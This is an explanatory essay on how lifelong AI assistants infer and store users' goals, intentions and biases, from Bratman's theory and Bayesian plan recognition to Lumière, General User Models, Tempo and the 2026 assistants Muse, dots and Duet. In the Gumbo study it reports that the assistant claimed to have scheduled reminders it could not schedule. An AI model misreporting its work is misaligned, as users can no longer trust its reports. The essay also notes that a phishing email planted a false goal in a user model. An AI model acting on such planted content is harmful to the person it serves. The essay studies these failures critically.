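# How AI assistants model the goals, attention, memory and biases of the people they serve over a lifetime

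## What a user model is, and why a lifelong assistant needs one

A user model is what a computer system represents about the person it serves. A music service has a small one, which might record that a listener skips jazz. A tutoring program has a bigger one, which records the steps of long division a pupil can already do. An AI assistant that looks after someone's mail, calendar and money for years needs a much larger one that covers what the person is trying to do, what they can attend to right now, what they have forgotten, and where their judgement tends to go wrong. Researchers have worked on parts of this since the 1980s. In the autumn of 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an assistant that acts without waiting for a request, so the subject has suddenly become practical.

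Suppose that Joan gets such an assistant at 25, when she starts work as a hospital pharmacist, and keeps it into her eighties. At 25 she looks at evening classes in Portuguese three times in one week but signs up for none of them. She may want to learn the language, move to Lisbon, or find a birthday present for her brother. At 38 she is checking a chemotherapy dose when her son's school emails that it is closing at noon. The assistant has to decide whether to interrupt an urgent task with an urgent message. At 52 she has promised a former trainee a reference by Friday and has not mentioned it for a month. She may have forgotten, written it at work, or quietly decided against it. At 67 she plans to rebuild her kitchen in six weeks, before her granddaughter comes to stay. Her last two renovations took fourteen weeks each, so she may be misjudging how long this one will take.

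Questions like these come up together most weeks of Joan's life, and the answer to one changes the others. Whether to interrupt her afternoon about the reference depends on whether she has forgotten it and how much she wants to write it. A lifelong assistant also has to keep old information but stop trusting some of it. A note from age 25 about moving to Lisbon is misleading when she is 67 if she gave up the idea at 30. But only an assistant with a long record could know about her earlier renovations, and a pattern of error in someone's estimates takes years to show because most people renovate few kitchens.

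### Goals, preferences, beliefs and biases

A *goal* is a state of affairs a person is trying to bring about, such as Joan's working new kitchen. An *intention* is a goal or plan the person has settled on and that now guides their actions. Joan intends to have the kitchen done, so she has booked a builder for 3 March and turned down a holiday that week. Learning Portuguese, at 25, was at most a goal, because she listened to a podcast now and then but never rearranged her week for it. The difference matters for reminders, because Joan will usually be glad to be reminded of an intention she has forgotten, while a reminder about something she never settled on is just nagging.

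A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes, and a person can have one without planning to act on it. For thirty years Joan has thought she would rather live in a house by the sea than in town, but she has never looked at one. An assistant that mistook this preference for a goal would wrongly start contacting estate agents for her.

A *belief* is something a person takes to be true, correctly or not. Joan believes that the work will take six weeks. The assistant may estimate fourteen from the old invoices, but it needs to keep the two estimates separate, because only Joan's explains what she does. If it assumed that she shared its estimate, it would take her booking as evidence that she doesn't mind the room being unfinished when her granddaughter arrives.

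A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard. Here the standard is how long the jobs actually take. If Joan's estimates were too short about as often as too long, that would be random error. If the builder hadn't told her about a rotten floor, she would have lacked information. Her estimates show bias only if they keep missing in the same direction when she had the facts, and two overruns are weak evidence of that. She may also know that the job will take fourteen weeks and tell the builder six to keep him moving. The booking looks the same in all these cases, but the useful response to each is different.

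### Three forms a user model can take

The oldest approach is to represent the things that matter as explicit variables and assign probabilities to their possible values. For Joan at 25, one variable would be her reason for browsing, which could be learning the language, moving to Lisbon or buying a present. The system gives each reason a probability, and the three add up to one. *Bayes' rule* is the standard way to update those probabilities after a new observation. The system multiplies each reason's previous probability by how probable the observation would be if that reason were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to one again.

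Suppose Joan now looks up rents in Lisbon. A person planning to move would very likely do that, and a person shopping for a brother's birthday hardly ever would, so the move becomes more probable and the present less so. The move may still not be the most likely explanation, because few people who browse language classes are about to emigrate, and the rule takes that initial improbability into account. This form gives the system a measure of its own uncertainty, which helps it choose between acting and asking. Its weakness is that somebody has to pick the possibilities in advance. If Joan is in fact preparing to meet a Portuguese half-sister, and that is not on the list, the system cannot infer it from any amount of evidence.

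Written statements avoid that problem. "Joan is learning Portuguese" and "Joan dislikes calls before nine" are user models of a sort, and a language model can read them before it answers her. ChatGPT works partly this way. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that it can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's own instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and that the user can review, change or remove what it has remembered. A sentence can express nearly anything, and Joan can check it without training. But a sentence doesn't include a probability unless someone writes one in, and it doesn't expire by itself, which is presumably why OpenAI's *Dreaming* lists staleness among the problems of memory over several years.

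The remaining form of user model is unwritten. A language model turns the text in front of it into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, layer after layer, and computes its reply from them. Suppose Joan types a terse question about milligrams per kilogram, with two abbreviations and no greeting. The activations may then contain patterns typical of messages from health professionals and from people in a hurry, and the answer may be short and technical even though no stored note describes her as either. To find out whether the activations contain such information, a researcher can train a small second program, a *probe*, to predict from them alone whether the writer is a health professional, and then test it on people who weren't in its training data. If the probe predicts well, the information is there. To learn whether the model uses it, the researcher has to alter the activations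 and see whether the answer changes.

Joan cannot open this kind of user model and correct it. Real assistants also combine it with other kinds, such as saved notes, which complicates the controls that companies offer. If Joan deletes the note that she is a pharmacist, the language model may still infer her profession from her vocabulary the next morning.

### The 2016 workshop

The proposal to put all of this into one assistant is a decade older than the current products. In May 2016 the US National Science Foundation sponsored a two-day workshop for psychologists, sociologists, roboticists and computer scientists to identify the research that such assistants would need. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Cynthia Breazeal of MIT and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google gave the keynote talks. The workshop's report, *Intelligent Cognitive Assistants*, recommends that assistants model the intentions and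 goals of the people they support. It also describes a "great opportunity" in detailed models of human cognition, and lists biases in judgement, attention, memory, perception and comprehension.

Participants organised the agenda by stages of life, an approach one discussion group called the "human life span as a roadmap". In education, from early childhood on, an assistant would follow a learner for years and keep estimating what that learner is just ready to attempt. For working life, participants imagined assistants that help groups run meetings, track who has promised what, and find agreement in tense discussions. All three discussion groups independently raised care in old age. Here the report describes an assistant that collects data unobtrusively, recognises the situation, works out what needs to happen next, and then acts or helps the person to act. Its examples include medication,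 household money and accident prevention. One group also asked whether an assistant should gratify the "now me" or remember things for the "future me".

The participants agreed that assistants should complement people and not replace them, but this principle is harder to apply than it looks. An assistant that writes Joan's reference for the trainee replaces her at one task and frees her evening for another. The report allows for this, since it objects only to systems aimed *solely* at replacing people in specific tasks, but it offers no test for when help has gone too far. Its advice on user models is also hard to apply, because it says assistants should have rich models of people but avoid knowing so much that people find them creepy. It also recommends that whatever an assistant learns be transparent and easy to correct, which is fairly achievable for written statements but not yet for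 activations.

The report is a research agenda based on a consensus of well-informed people, not on a trial of an assistant, and their field had built little of what they were describing. The participants were perhaps too relaxed about bias. They considered many biases, such as confirmation bias (giving more credit to evidence that fits what one already thinks), to be well understood as limits of cognition. Even if that is true of people on average, an assistant could still be unable to tell whether Joan has misjudged her kitchen. The participants seem prescient in expecting some of the century's major struggles to be over who controls these assistants and the data behind them.

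### The products of late 2026

Meta was the first of the three companies to release its assistant, Muse, on 8 September 2026, in the United States and for adults only. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hopes for an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about" (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the assistant learns from conversations, remembers what matters to a person and can act on a detail mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions when it is time to send dinner invitations. Users can tell it to forget specific things. Meta says that Muse does not share conversations with the company's advertising systems, and that users can opt out of having their interactions used to train Meta's models.

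Most of what Muse does is free, and people who want more can subscribe. Zuckerberg has said that Meta also plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a news summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. That would give Meta a stake in whether Joan buys the oak worktop, even if no advertiser learns that she wanted one.

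OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, agents that keep working between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI says on its Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), that a dot gradually learns the user's preferences, way of thinking and expected quality of work. Dots also remember past conversations and decisions, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (2026). With a feature from November, a dot that has access to someone's health data can propose another time for a workout when a meeting gets in the way. Even this modest service draws on a user model, because to do it well the dot needs the person's goal, their calendar and some idea of when the suggestion would be welcome.

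Users pay for dots through a ChatGPT subscription. At launch, a personal account needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to the Plus plan worldwide, and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* claims that they "learn what matters to you". Plus costs $20 a month, as Bonifacic (2026) notes in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, and dots cost nothing extra. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the company limited the initial release because dots need a lot of computing and because a small release would help the company and its users learn how people use them.

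Anthropic's Duet is the least widely available. *Introducing Claude Duet* (21 October 2026) announced a research preview, open by waitlist to Pro and Max subscribers in the United States, so subscriptions fund this one too. Anthropic's main claim, in *Claude Duet*, is that the assistant "understands what needs your attention". The company says Duet sends a briefing each morning and then stays quiet until something needs the user's attention. Duet starts with the memory the user has already built up in the Claude app. In Anthropic's demonstration, it draws up a 41-item checklist for a café owner's new branch, based on the owner's last two openings.

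All of these descriptions come from the sellers. Meta's release gives no figure for how often Muse is right about what matters to somebody. Outside accounts are encouraging but anecdotal. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026) describes useful daily prompts, such as a reminder to answer a message by its stated deadline, and judges from early testing that Muse and dots manage to be forward without being annoying. Siegler is an investor and an enthusiast, and had known these products for only weeks. Compared with the 2016 list, Meta's release covers goals and memory at some length but doesn't address errors of judgement. Both Muse and dots launched for adults only, so they don't yet cover the childhood end of the workshop's roadmap.

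## Inferring what a person is trying to do now

Suppose Joan, at 38, has spent several evenings reading about Boston. She may be planning a family holiday or thinking of moving there. If her assistant guesses a holiday, it will look for hotels, and if it guesses a move, it will look into rents and pharmacists' licences. How firmly she has decided also matters. A list of removal firms will annoy her if she is only daydreaming about a move, and will come too late if she has already resigned from the hospital.

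### Intending is more than wanting

Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) gives the most influential account of being settled on something. Bratman objected to the view, held by some philosophers, that an intention is just a combination of desires and beliefs, because it leaves out planning. Given everything she wants and believes, Joan might find Boston and Chicago equally attractive places to move to and still settle on Boston. She then stops reading about Chicago and gives notice at work, although she likes Chicago as much as ever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), intentions on Bratman's account control conduct, and people tend to keep them without reconsidering and reason from them about what to do next. The plans usually start out incomplete. Joan can settle on moving in August before she knows how to get a piano to Boston.

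Intentions, unlike desires, also have to be consistent with each other. Bratman could rationally want to play basketball and finish a paper today while knowing he had time for only one, but he couldn't rationally intend to do both. An assistant doesn't need to resolve a clash between Joan's desires, but if two of her apparent intentions clash, she has probably forgotten or dropped one, or the assistant has misread her.

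A desire is a weaker guide to action than an intention because it has to compete with all the person's other desires. Bratman calls a desire to play basketball "merely a potential influencer of my conduct" (quoted in Payne, 2013, *Practical Reasoning Agents*). In two studies, with 188 and 249 participants, Perugini and Bagozzi (2004), in *The distinction between desires and intentions*, found the same difference in what people reported. Their desires were less connected to their actions than their intentions were, and took longer to act on. People also thought an action was more feasible if they intended it as well as desired it. This difference appeared over one to four weeks but disappeared at four months, so an assistant should probably put less weight on the distinction for distant plans.

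Desires still matter once someone has formed an intention. Prestwich, Perugini and Hurling (2008), in *Goal desires moderate intention-behaviour relations*, measured people's intentions about eating fruit or drinking alcohol and later checked what they did. How well the intentions predicted behaviour depended on how much people desired the underlying goal.

Bratman argues that people can try to do something without intending to do it, which makes it risky to infer intentions from behaviour. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows that the machines are linked so that he can't hit both. Trying for both is sensible because it raises his chance of hitting one. But he can't rationally intend to hit both, so he must be trying to hit each target without intending to hit it. Similarly, if Joan applies for jobs at hospitals in Boston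 and Chicago, she is trying for both posts but doesn't yet intend to take either. An assistant that saw only the Boston application could easily conclude that she had already decided on Boston.

### The belief-desire-intention model

Computer scientists took up Bratman's theory because a machine that reweighed all its options at every moment would never get anything done. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposed that a machine's existing plans should limit how much further reasoning it does. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) then expressed much of the theory in formal logic, with intention as a basic notion alongside belief and desire.

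In the resulting belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, a program's beliefs are what it takes to be true, its desires are the outcomes it might pursue, and its intentions are the outcomes it has committed to. Payne's lecture slides describe a cycle in which the program observes the world, updates its beliefs, lists its options, and chooses which to commit to. It then makes a plan and carries it out one step at a time, checking after each step whether the rest will still work.

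The difficult part is deciding when to give up an intention. Payne retells a story by the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque about Willie, a household robot. Willie's owner asks for a beer and then says "Never mind", but a minute later Willie brings the beer anyway. The manufacturer adjusts Willie to drop a commitment once it becomes impossible to fulfil. Willie then fetches the owner's last beer, smashes the bottle on the way, and explains that the commitment no longer applies.

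A user model has a similar problem. An assistant can easily drop the move to Boston from Joan's intentions once she has moved, or once the hospital there has turned her down. But most plans that people abandon are still possible, so the assistant also has to notice when her reason for moving has gone, which may not show in her calendar.

BDI began as a way to build machines with intentions of their own, but it can also describe the user. *Satori* (Li, Turakhia and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way in an augmented-reality headset that guides people through everyday physical tasks. The system models the wearer's beliefs, such as whether they know where a tool is and how to use it, their desire, which is the goal of the task, and their intention, which is the next step they need to take. In a study with 16 people and four tasks, participants rated its guidance about as useful and well timed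 as guidance that professional designers had prepared by hand, though a study this small could have missed a fairly large difference. Satori's "intention" also involves much less than Bratman's, since a next step such as picking up a screwdriver doesn't require a person to commit to it weeks ahead and keep to it despite second thoughts.

### From actions to goals

An assistant still needs a way to get from Joan's searches to her goal. The oldest method is *plan recognition*, which matches what someone does against a library of known plans. Kautz's *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition* gave the first formal description of it in the 1980s. Horton and Hirst (1993) use the example of a PhD, which consists of taking courses, passing a qualifying exam and writing a thesis. When someone enrols in a course, the system looks up every plan that includes that step, which might be a PhD, a professional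 certificate or a hobby. If the person then registers for a qualifying exam, the PhD explains both actions, while the hobby would need a second plan to account for the exam. Kautz's method prefers the explanations with the fewest separate plans, and accepts only the conclusions that those explanations all share.

This works well when the steps are distinctive. Reading about Boston is a step in both of Joan's possible plans, and a library of steps contains nothing about holidays being more common than moves. For that the system needs Bayes' rule, which looks like this as a formula:

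P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The upright bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that before Joan looks up Boston's school districts, a holiday has a probability of 0.7 and a move 0.3. Someone planning a holiday might do that search with probability 0.05, and someone planning a move with probability 0.6. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities gives 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 for the holiday and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for the move. Dividing 0.18 by the total of 0.215 gives the move a probability of about 0.84, up from 0.3 before the search.

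A system can easily infer too much from repeated behavior. If Joan looks up school districts again the next evening and the system counts that as independent evidence, its probability of a move jumps to 0.98. But people often repeat a search because they didn't finish reading, and Joan would be just as likely to do that if she were only curious about American schools.

The result also depends heavily on the 0.05 and the 0.6, which somebody has to supply. *Inverse planning*, which the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum set out in 2009, can calculate such numbers. An ordinary planning program starts with a goal and works out which actions would serve it. Inverse planning does this for every goal the person might have, to find which of them would have made the observed actions sensible. It doesn't need a stored list of steps for each plan, so it can interpret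 a route that nobody has taken before.

People don't always choose the best action, so the method needs a rule for imperfect choice. The usual one is *noisy rationality*:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of that action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

Here "value" means how well an action serves the goal, and exp is the exponential function, which turns differences in value into ratios of probability. β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. If one of two actions is worth 2 points more than the other, a person with a β of 0 chooses at random, so they pick the better action 50% of the time. They pick it 88% of the time if β is 1 and 99.8% of the time if β is 3.

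A high β therefore lets the system learn quickly from a few actions, but also makes it overreact to a stray one. If Joan's son borrows her laptop and clicks on something a house-hunter would hardly ever choose, a system with β at 3 may almost rule out the move. The rule also treats every mistake as random, so if someone errs in the same direction every time, the system can mistake those errors for preferences.

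Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning by showing people short animations of a figure moving around obstacles towards one of several marked places, and asking where it was going. The model's answers closely matched people's, especially when it allowed for the figure changing its mind on the way. So inverse planning describes well how people guess at goals in a simple setting. The experiment can't show that inverse planning would be right about Joan, because the figures had no goals beyond those the experimenters gave them.

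### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Microsoft had tried probabilistic goal inference on real software well before this, in its Lumière project, which began in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), which first appeared in 1998, describes the work. Its lead author, Eric Horvitz, later spoke at the 2016 workshop.

The team first tested whether people could infer what a user was trying to do. They gave volunteers tasks in Excel and told them that an experimental help system was monitoring their work. In fact, experts in another room were watching a copy of the screen and typing the advice. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and sometimes they were confused until they suddenly realized the answer.

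Bad advice did more harm than the team seems to have expected. Volunteers took it seriously and began to experiment with whatever feature the expert had mentioned. The experts took this as confirmation of their guess about the volunteer's goal and gave more advice along the same lines. Any assistant that makes suggestions can make the same mistake. If it shows Joan flats in Boston and she clicks on a few out of curiosity, it has helped to produce the evidence that she is moving. With practice, the experts became more cautious and started to phrase advice as "if you are trying to do x, then...".

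The studies also showed which actions suggest that a user may need help. Horvitz and colleagues list signs such as wandering through menus, pausing suddenly after a burst of activity, undoing an action straight away, and taking more steps than a task needs. Their prototype turned raw mouse and keyboard events into such signs and fed them to a model covering about 40 problems that Excel users have. Older signs counted for less, and experts set a "half-life" for some of them, measured in later user actions. The prototype also kept a lasting record of which tasks the user had mastered. In one example, the user searches through several menus, selects the whole spreadsheet and stops. The estimated probability that the user wants help then passes a threshold that the user can adjust, and a small window offers help. If the user ignores it, the window shows a brief apology and disappears.

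Microsoft released a much reduced version of Lumière in January 1997 as the Office Assistant, which many people remember as the paperclip Clippy. It covered thousands of goals in each program, but in less depth than the prototype. It kept no lasting profile of the user, ignored the user's competence, and considered only a few recent actions. It ignored even those when the user typed a question. Microsoft also left out the part that used probabilities to decide when to offer unrequested help, so the results of the inference appeared only when the user asked for help. Clippy became notorious for interrupting, but it didn't use Lumière's method of deciding when to interrupt, so its reputation is poor evidence against that method. Nor is it evidence for the method, and Horvitz and colleagues don't report how often the prototype was right.

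### General User Models

Lumière needed a special version of Excel and experts to specify the possible problems in advance. Large language models remove both requirements. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, May 2025) describes a system that watches a person's screen and writes down what it infers in ordinary English. Each statement in the resulting General User Model, or GUM, has a confidence score. Shaikh's GUM inferred from a wedding invitation that he was going to a friend's wedding and, with less confidence, that he needed to buy or rent a suit.

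A vision model first turns screenshots into a written account of what the person is doing. Four modules then process it.

- *Audit* runs before anything enters the model. It looks up what the GUM already knows about the person's habits of sharing information, and asks whether they would expect this item to go to an AI system. If the person is typing a bank password, it should block the observation.
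- *Propose* asks a language model to explain what the observation suggests about the person, to put that into a statement, and to score its confidence from 1 to 10. It also scores how quickly the statement will go out of date, since "is eating ice cream" won't be true for as long as "is a PhD student".
- *Retrieve* finds earlier statements on the same subject, favouring recent ones and avoiding near-duplicates.
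- *Revise* gives the old and new statements to the language model, together with the evidence behind them, and has it rewrite them and score them again. A statement whose confidence falls to zero stays on record, but searches skip it by default.

The paper's example of revision starts with two statements about its first author, each with a confidence of 6. One was that he looked at ice cream recipes while writing, and the other was that he had sent some to a colleague during a meeting. Revise merged them into the statement that he was "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. That may be true, but it infers a failing from two things he did. The score is the language model's own estimate of how good the evidence is, not the output of Bayes' rule.

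The decay score would also need work before anyone used it for years. Shaikh and colleagues describe its scale inconsistently. In one place a score of 1 marks something that hardly fades, but in their retrieval formula a higher score makes a statement fade faster. The formula gives each statement a weight of exp(−2 × decay × age in days), so even a statement with a decay of only 0.1 keeps a quarter of its weight after a week and a quarter of one percent after a month. An application can search without decay, and the fading hardly matters in a five-day trial. But a formula that gives "Joan has a son" almost no weight after a month is unsuitable for a lifelong assistant.

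#### The email study

Eighteen people, mostly from one academic institution and with a median age of 26, let the system read their last 200 emails. Each then judged ten statements from the full system and ten from each of two cut-down versions. They rated 76.15% of the full system's statements accurate, including all of those with top confidence.

The overall accuracy of 76% is decent but hard to interpret. One statement that participants judged correct was that the person "is aware of the risks associated with investing", which is true of nearly every adult. Participants did not rate statements about one another, so it is unclear how much of the 76% reflects knowledge of the individual. The cut-down versions were about as accurate, at 73% and 74%, although participants preferred the full system's statements when they compared them.

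The stronger evidence for the full system comes from its confidence scores. Shaikh and colleagues measured these with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the statement was true, 0 if it was false). Lower is better, and a system that gave every statement 50% confidence would score 0.25. The full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 for a version that revised statements without retrieving related ones. That is a real improvement, but a system that gave every statement 76% confidence would have scored 0.18. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much when an assistant might act on the statements.

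The perfect result at top confidence probably rests on few statements. If the sample was spread evenly over the ten levels of confidence, there were about 18 at the top, and 18 correct out of 18 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. Shaikh and colleagues also report a handful of high-confidence errors. One participant's GUM treated a phishing email as a sign of genuine interest, with fairly high confidence. This was an accident, but it shows how a stranger could plant a false goal in someone's user model by sending them an email. The same participant flagged three of the seven statements marked as privacy breaches in the whole study.

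#### Five people for five days

The other study tested Gumbo, a GUM-based assistant that suggests things to do and carries out those it can. Five people, who all knew the researchers or knew someone who did, let it watch their screens for five days, and it made no suggestions on the first day. Participants judged 79% of the sampled statements accurate. The Brier score was 0.28, worse than if the system had assigned 50% confidence to every statement, again because it assigned too little confidence to true statements.

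One of Gumbo's best suggestions was a plan for a participant who was about to move across the country. The plan took account of the budget, the roommate and the moving date, although half of the relevant conversation wasn't in English. Participants rated a quarter of all suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. About a fifth were promising but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. It told one participant that it had scheduled reminders, which it couldn't do. It also tended to suggest things that people were already doing or had just finished, so it had identified the goal but not how far along they were.

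Samples this small can show that something is possible and reveal unexpected kinds of failure, such as the phishing email, but they are poor evidence that a failure is rare. A problem that affects one user in ten has a 59% chance of affecting none of five users and a 15% chance of affecting none of 18. Neither study included many people unlike the researchers, and Shaikh and colleagues say their results probably apply best to technical users who know AI. The Gumbo study also had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the user model and how much from having a language model make unprompted suggestions.

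### When to ask instead

An assistant that is 84% sure Joan is moving could ask her. Horvitz and colleagues raised this option in 1998 and suggested calculating how much an answer would be worth. Say the right help with a move gains Joan 10 points, the same help loses her 20 if she isn't moving, and a question loses her 1. (The actual harm of an interruption is harder to establish.) If the assistant acts at once, the expected result is 0.84 × 10 − 0.16 × 20, or 5.2 points. If it asks first and helps only if she says yes, the expected result is 0.84 × 10 − 1, or 7.4. With these numbers, asking is best whenever the probability of a move is between 10% and 95%. Below that range the assistant should do nothing, and above it the assistant should help without asking. The range widens as a wrong guess does more damage, so an assistant should ask before contacting removal firms even if it would bookmark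 a page about schools without asking.

Chatbots have tended to ask too few clarifying questions. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, a 2025 analysis of chat logs by Shaikh, Horvitz and others, found that language models were a third as likely as people to start a clarification. But the GUM paper fairly criticizes the opposite fault, asking users for information the chatbot could have observed. When someone editing a paper types "help me with this section", the chatbot asks which section, even though the answer is on the screen.

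So questions are most useful when the assistant can't find the answer by observing. One Gumbo user would have liked it to check its less confident guesses with him, such as whether he knew how to use PowerPoint. Shaikh and colleagues also propose asking for confirmation when new information seems out of character for the user, which might have caught the phishing email.

An assistant can also spread its questions over time. In *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a simulated household robot watched a person's first task of the hour, inferred the broader intention, such as setting the table for dinner, and then guessed the remaining tasks. The person gave feedback only at the end of the day, and the robot used it to do better the next day. A language model simulated the people, who were presumably more willing to give daily feedback than Joan would be. Saving questions for the evening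 is a sensible way to learn about habits, but it doesn't help when a removal van has to be booked by noon.

Asking Joan whether she has decided to move is useful because she can know the answer before she does anything that would reveal it. The question should also let her say she is undecided. If she is, and the assistant accepts only "moving" or "not moving", it will record an intention she doesn't have.

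## Long-term goals and how they change

Joan's assistant can mark her move to Boston as complete once she has a flat and a job there, but no list of tasks would complete her goal of being a good mother to her son. That goal includes school runs when she is 38 and looking after his daughter when she is 67, and it might be a reason to move to Boston or to stay where she is. An assistant that stored it as a very long task would keep looking for the next step and the deadline, and would probably file the babysitting under something else.

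In the 1980s the psychologist Robert Emmons called long-lasting pursuits that organise many activities *personal strivings*. His examples in *Striving for the Sacred* (2005) range from doing what pleases God to keeping one's beagles healthy. In his account, people are conscious of their strivings but never fully satisfy them. Strivings show what people are trying to do, which may differ from what they actually do. For example, someone can sincerely strive to be patient and still shout at their children most mornings.

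Unlike intentions, which have to be consistent, strivings often conflict. Joan can spend decades trying both to excel at work and to be home for supper. In *Conflict among personal strivings* (1988), Emmons and Laura King asked 88 undergraduates to list 15 strivings each and rate how much they conflicted. Students with more conflict had more negative moods and more physical complaints, and their conflict ratings were stable a year later. So if two of Joan's strivings clash, an assistant shouldn't assume it has misread one.

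### From screenshots to strivings

A system that watches Joan's screen sees clicks, and has to infer from them something as broad as motherhood. Activity Theory, developed by the Soviet psychologist Aleksei Leont'ev, divides behaviour into levels that can help connect the two. In *The Problem of Activity and Psychology*, he distinguishes an *activity*, which has a motive, from an *action*, which has a conscious goal, and an *operation*, which depends on the conditions in which someone acts. For a learner driver, changing gear is an action that takes full attention. Later it becomes an operation within the action of speeding up, and the driver hardly notices it.

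Leont'ev also points out that people can travel to the same place with different motives, and that one motive can lead to many different actions. This makes it hard to infer motives from actions, however good the record is.

In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) added strivings above Leont'ev's three levels and built Tempo, a system that infers all four. Some of them had worked on the General User Model, which mostly captures what a person is doing at a given moment.

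Tempo begins with twelve questions about the user's roles, routines, worries and priorities, but doesn't ask for their goals. Then it filters and transcribes screenshots, much as the General User Model does, and picks out operations, such as browsing search results for classical music. An operation records what happened but not why.

A language model next divides the operations into actions, starting a new one when the person's intent seems to change. If someone messages a friend about a football match, looks up a player's retirement and reads his biography, that is one action across three apps. Tempo also records which actions followed or overlapped each other, and uses this timing and the actions' content to group them into activities over several days. For example, the paper's first author had watched classical concerts, ordered food, researched health-monitoring services and followed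 election news, which Tempo grouped as managing homesickness.

In the last step, the language model proposes strivings that would explain several activities, then criticises and revises them. One check is a "completability test", which classes any goal the user could tick off as a project rather than a striving. Tempo inferred from the first author's homesickness and his research into health monitoring for his family that he was trying to preserve his cultural identity and family ties while living abroad.

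The user can rewrite a striving or an activity, merge two of them, remove one, or move an activity under a different striving. The first author noticed that Tempo had interpreted messages about ethics paperwork as an effort to raise his professional profile. When he removed that activity, Tempo reassigned the messages to his research and merged two strivings into one. Edits also constrain Tempo's later inferences. Tempo includes them in later prompts and, because a language model can ignore a prompt, ordinary code blocks the model from changing wording the user has edited.

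Sapkota and colleagues use an example much like Joan's to explain why users need to edit inferred goals. Someone uses a spreadsheet to check whether they can afford to live in an unfamiliar city, and texts their partner about schools there. Tempo might infer that they are trying to move somewhere cheaper, which is a project by Tempo's own test. The user might correct this to building a stable home for a growing family. But someone else could do the same things because they want to leave a community where they no longer belong. A bigger flat in their current town might suit the first person but wouldn't help the second.

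### A week with Tempo

Sapkota and colleagues recruited 19 people and got enough data from 14, of whom 11 were PhD students or postdocs. Tempo ran on their laptops for a week, alongside two simplified versions. One lacked the user's answers to the twelve questions. The other lacked both those answers and the levels, and inferred strivings directly from recent observations. Participants then rated the strivings on a scale from −3 to +3 without knowing which version had produced them.

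| Version | Accurate | Matters to me | Set reflects my motives | Strivings per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Tempo | 1.25 | 1.46 | 0.57 | 4.9 |
| No answers from user | 1.20 | 1.16 | 0.79 | 6.1 |
| No answers, no levels | 1.37 | 1.38 | 0.07 | 6.6 |

Participants rated 80% of the strivings from the full version of Tempo at least 1 for accuracy. This is a good result for very little data, since the typical participant supplied about 1,500 usable screenshots, or roughly three hours of active screen time. But the simplest version had slightly higher average accuracy, and 79% of its strivings were also rated at least 1.

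With everything else held constant, the user's answers improved the ratings of individual strivings by 0.29 points across four measures (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.57). They also caused some confident mistakes. One participant had to point out that they were not switching careers to software engineering.

The levels made no clear difference to individual strivings, but they made the whole set more representative of the person, by 0.72 points (0.10 to 1.34). One participant said that without the levels, more of the statements described things they just did, such as watching YouTube. The 0.72-point improvement is the best evidence for Tempo's design, but some of it may come from memory rather than the levels, because the simplest version could use only as many past observations as fitted into the language model's input.

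Participants also found the levels much easier to check. When they could trace a striving down through activities and actions, 93% said they understood why Tempo had inferred it, compared with 43% when they had only the strivings from the simplest version and the screenshots behind them.

The accuracy ratings are probably too high for all three versions. People tend to accept vague descriptions as uniquely true of themselves (the *Barnum effect*). Sapkota and colleagues report that several participants accepted strivings without checking the evidence, and a striving about becoming an established researcher would have suited most of this sample. As in the evaluation of the General User Model, participants didn't rate any strivings inferred from other people's screens.

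Being watched also changed some people's behaviour. One participant worked harder than usual and another suppressed distractions, so Tempo may have modelled the people they wanted to be. Its data came only from their laptops, so it captured too much of their work and too little of their families and health.

Sapkota and colleagues acknowledge that one week is too short to tell whether the strivings are stable over months. Participants also edited their strivings only once, at the end, so nobody yet knows whether a user's corrections improve Tempo's later inferences.

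### The argument for co-creation

Sapkota and colleagues argue that a system and the person it serves should co-create the person's life goals, with the system proposing descriptions and the person reshaping them. They think the system should not infer the goals by itself or rely on the person to state them in advance.

The argument starts from the claim that the same behaviour is compatible with several goals. The relocation example shows this, and the claim is hard to dispute.

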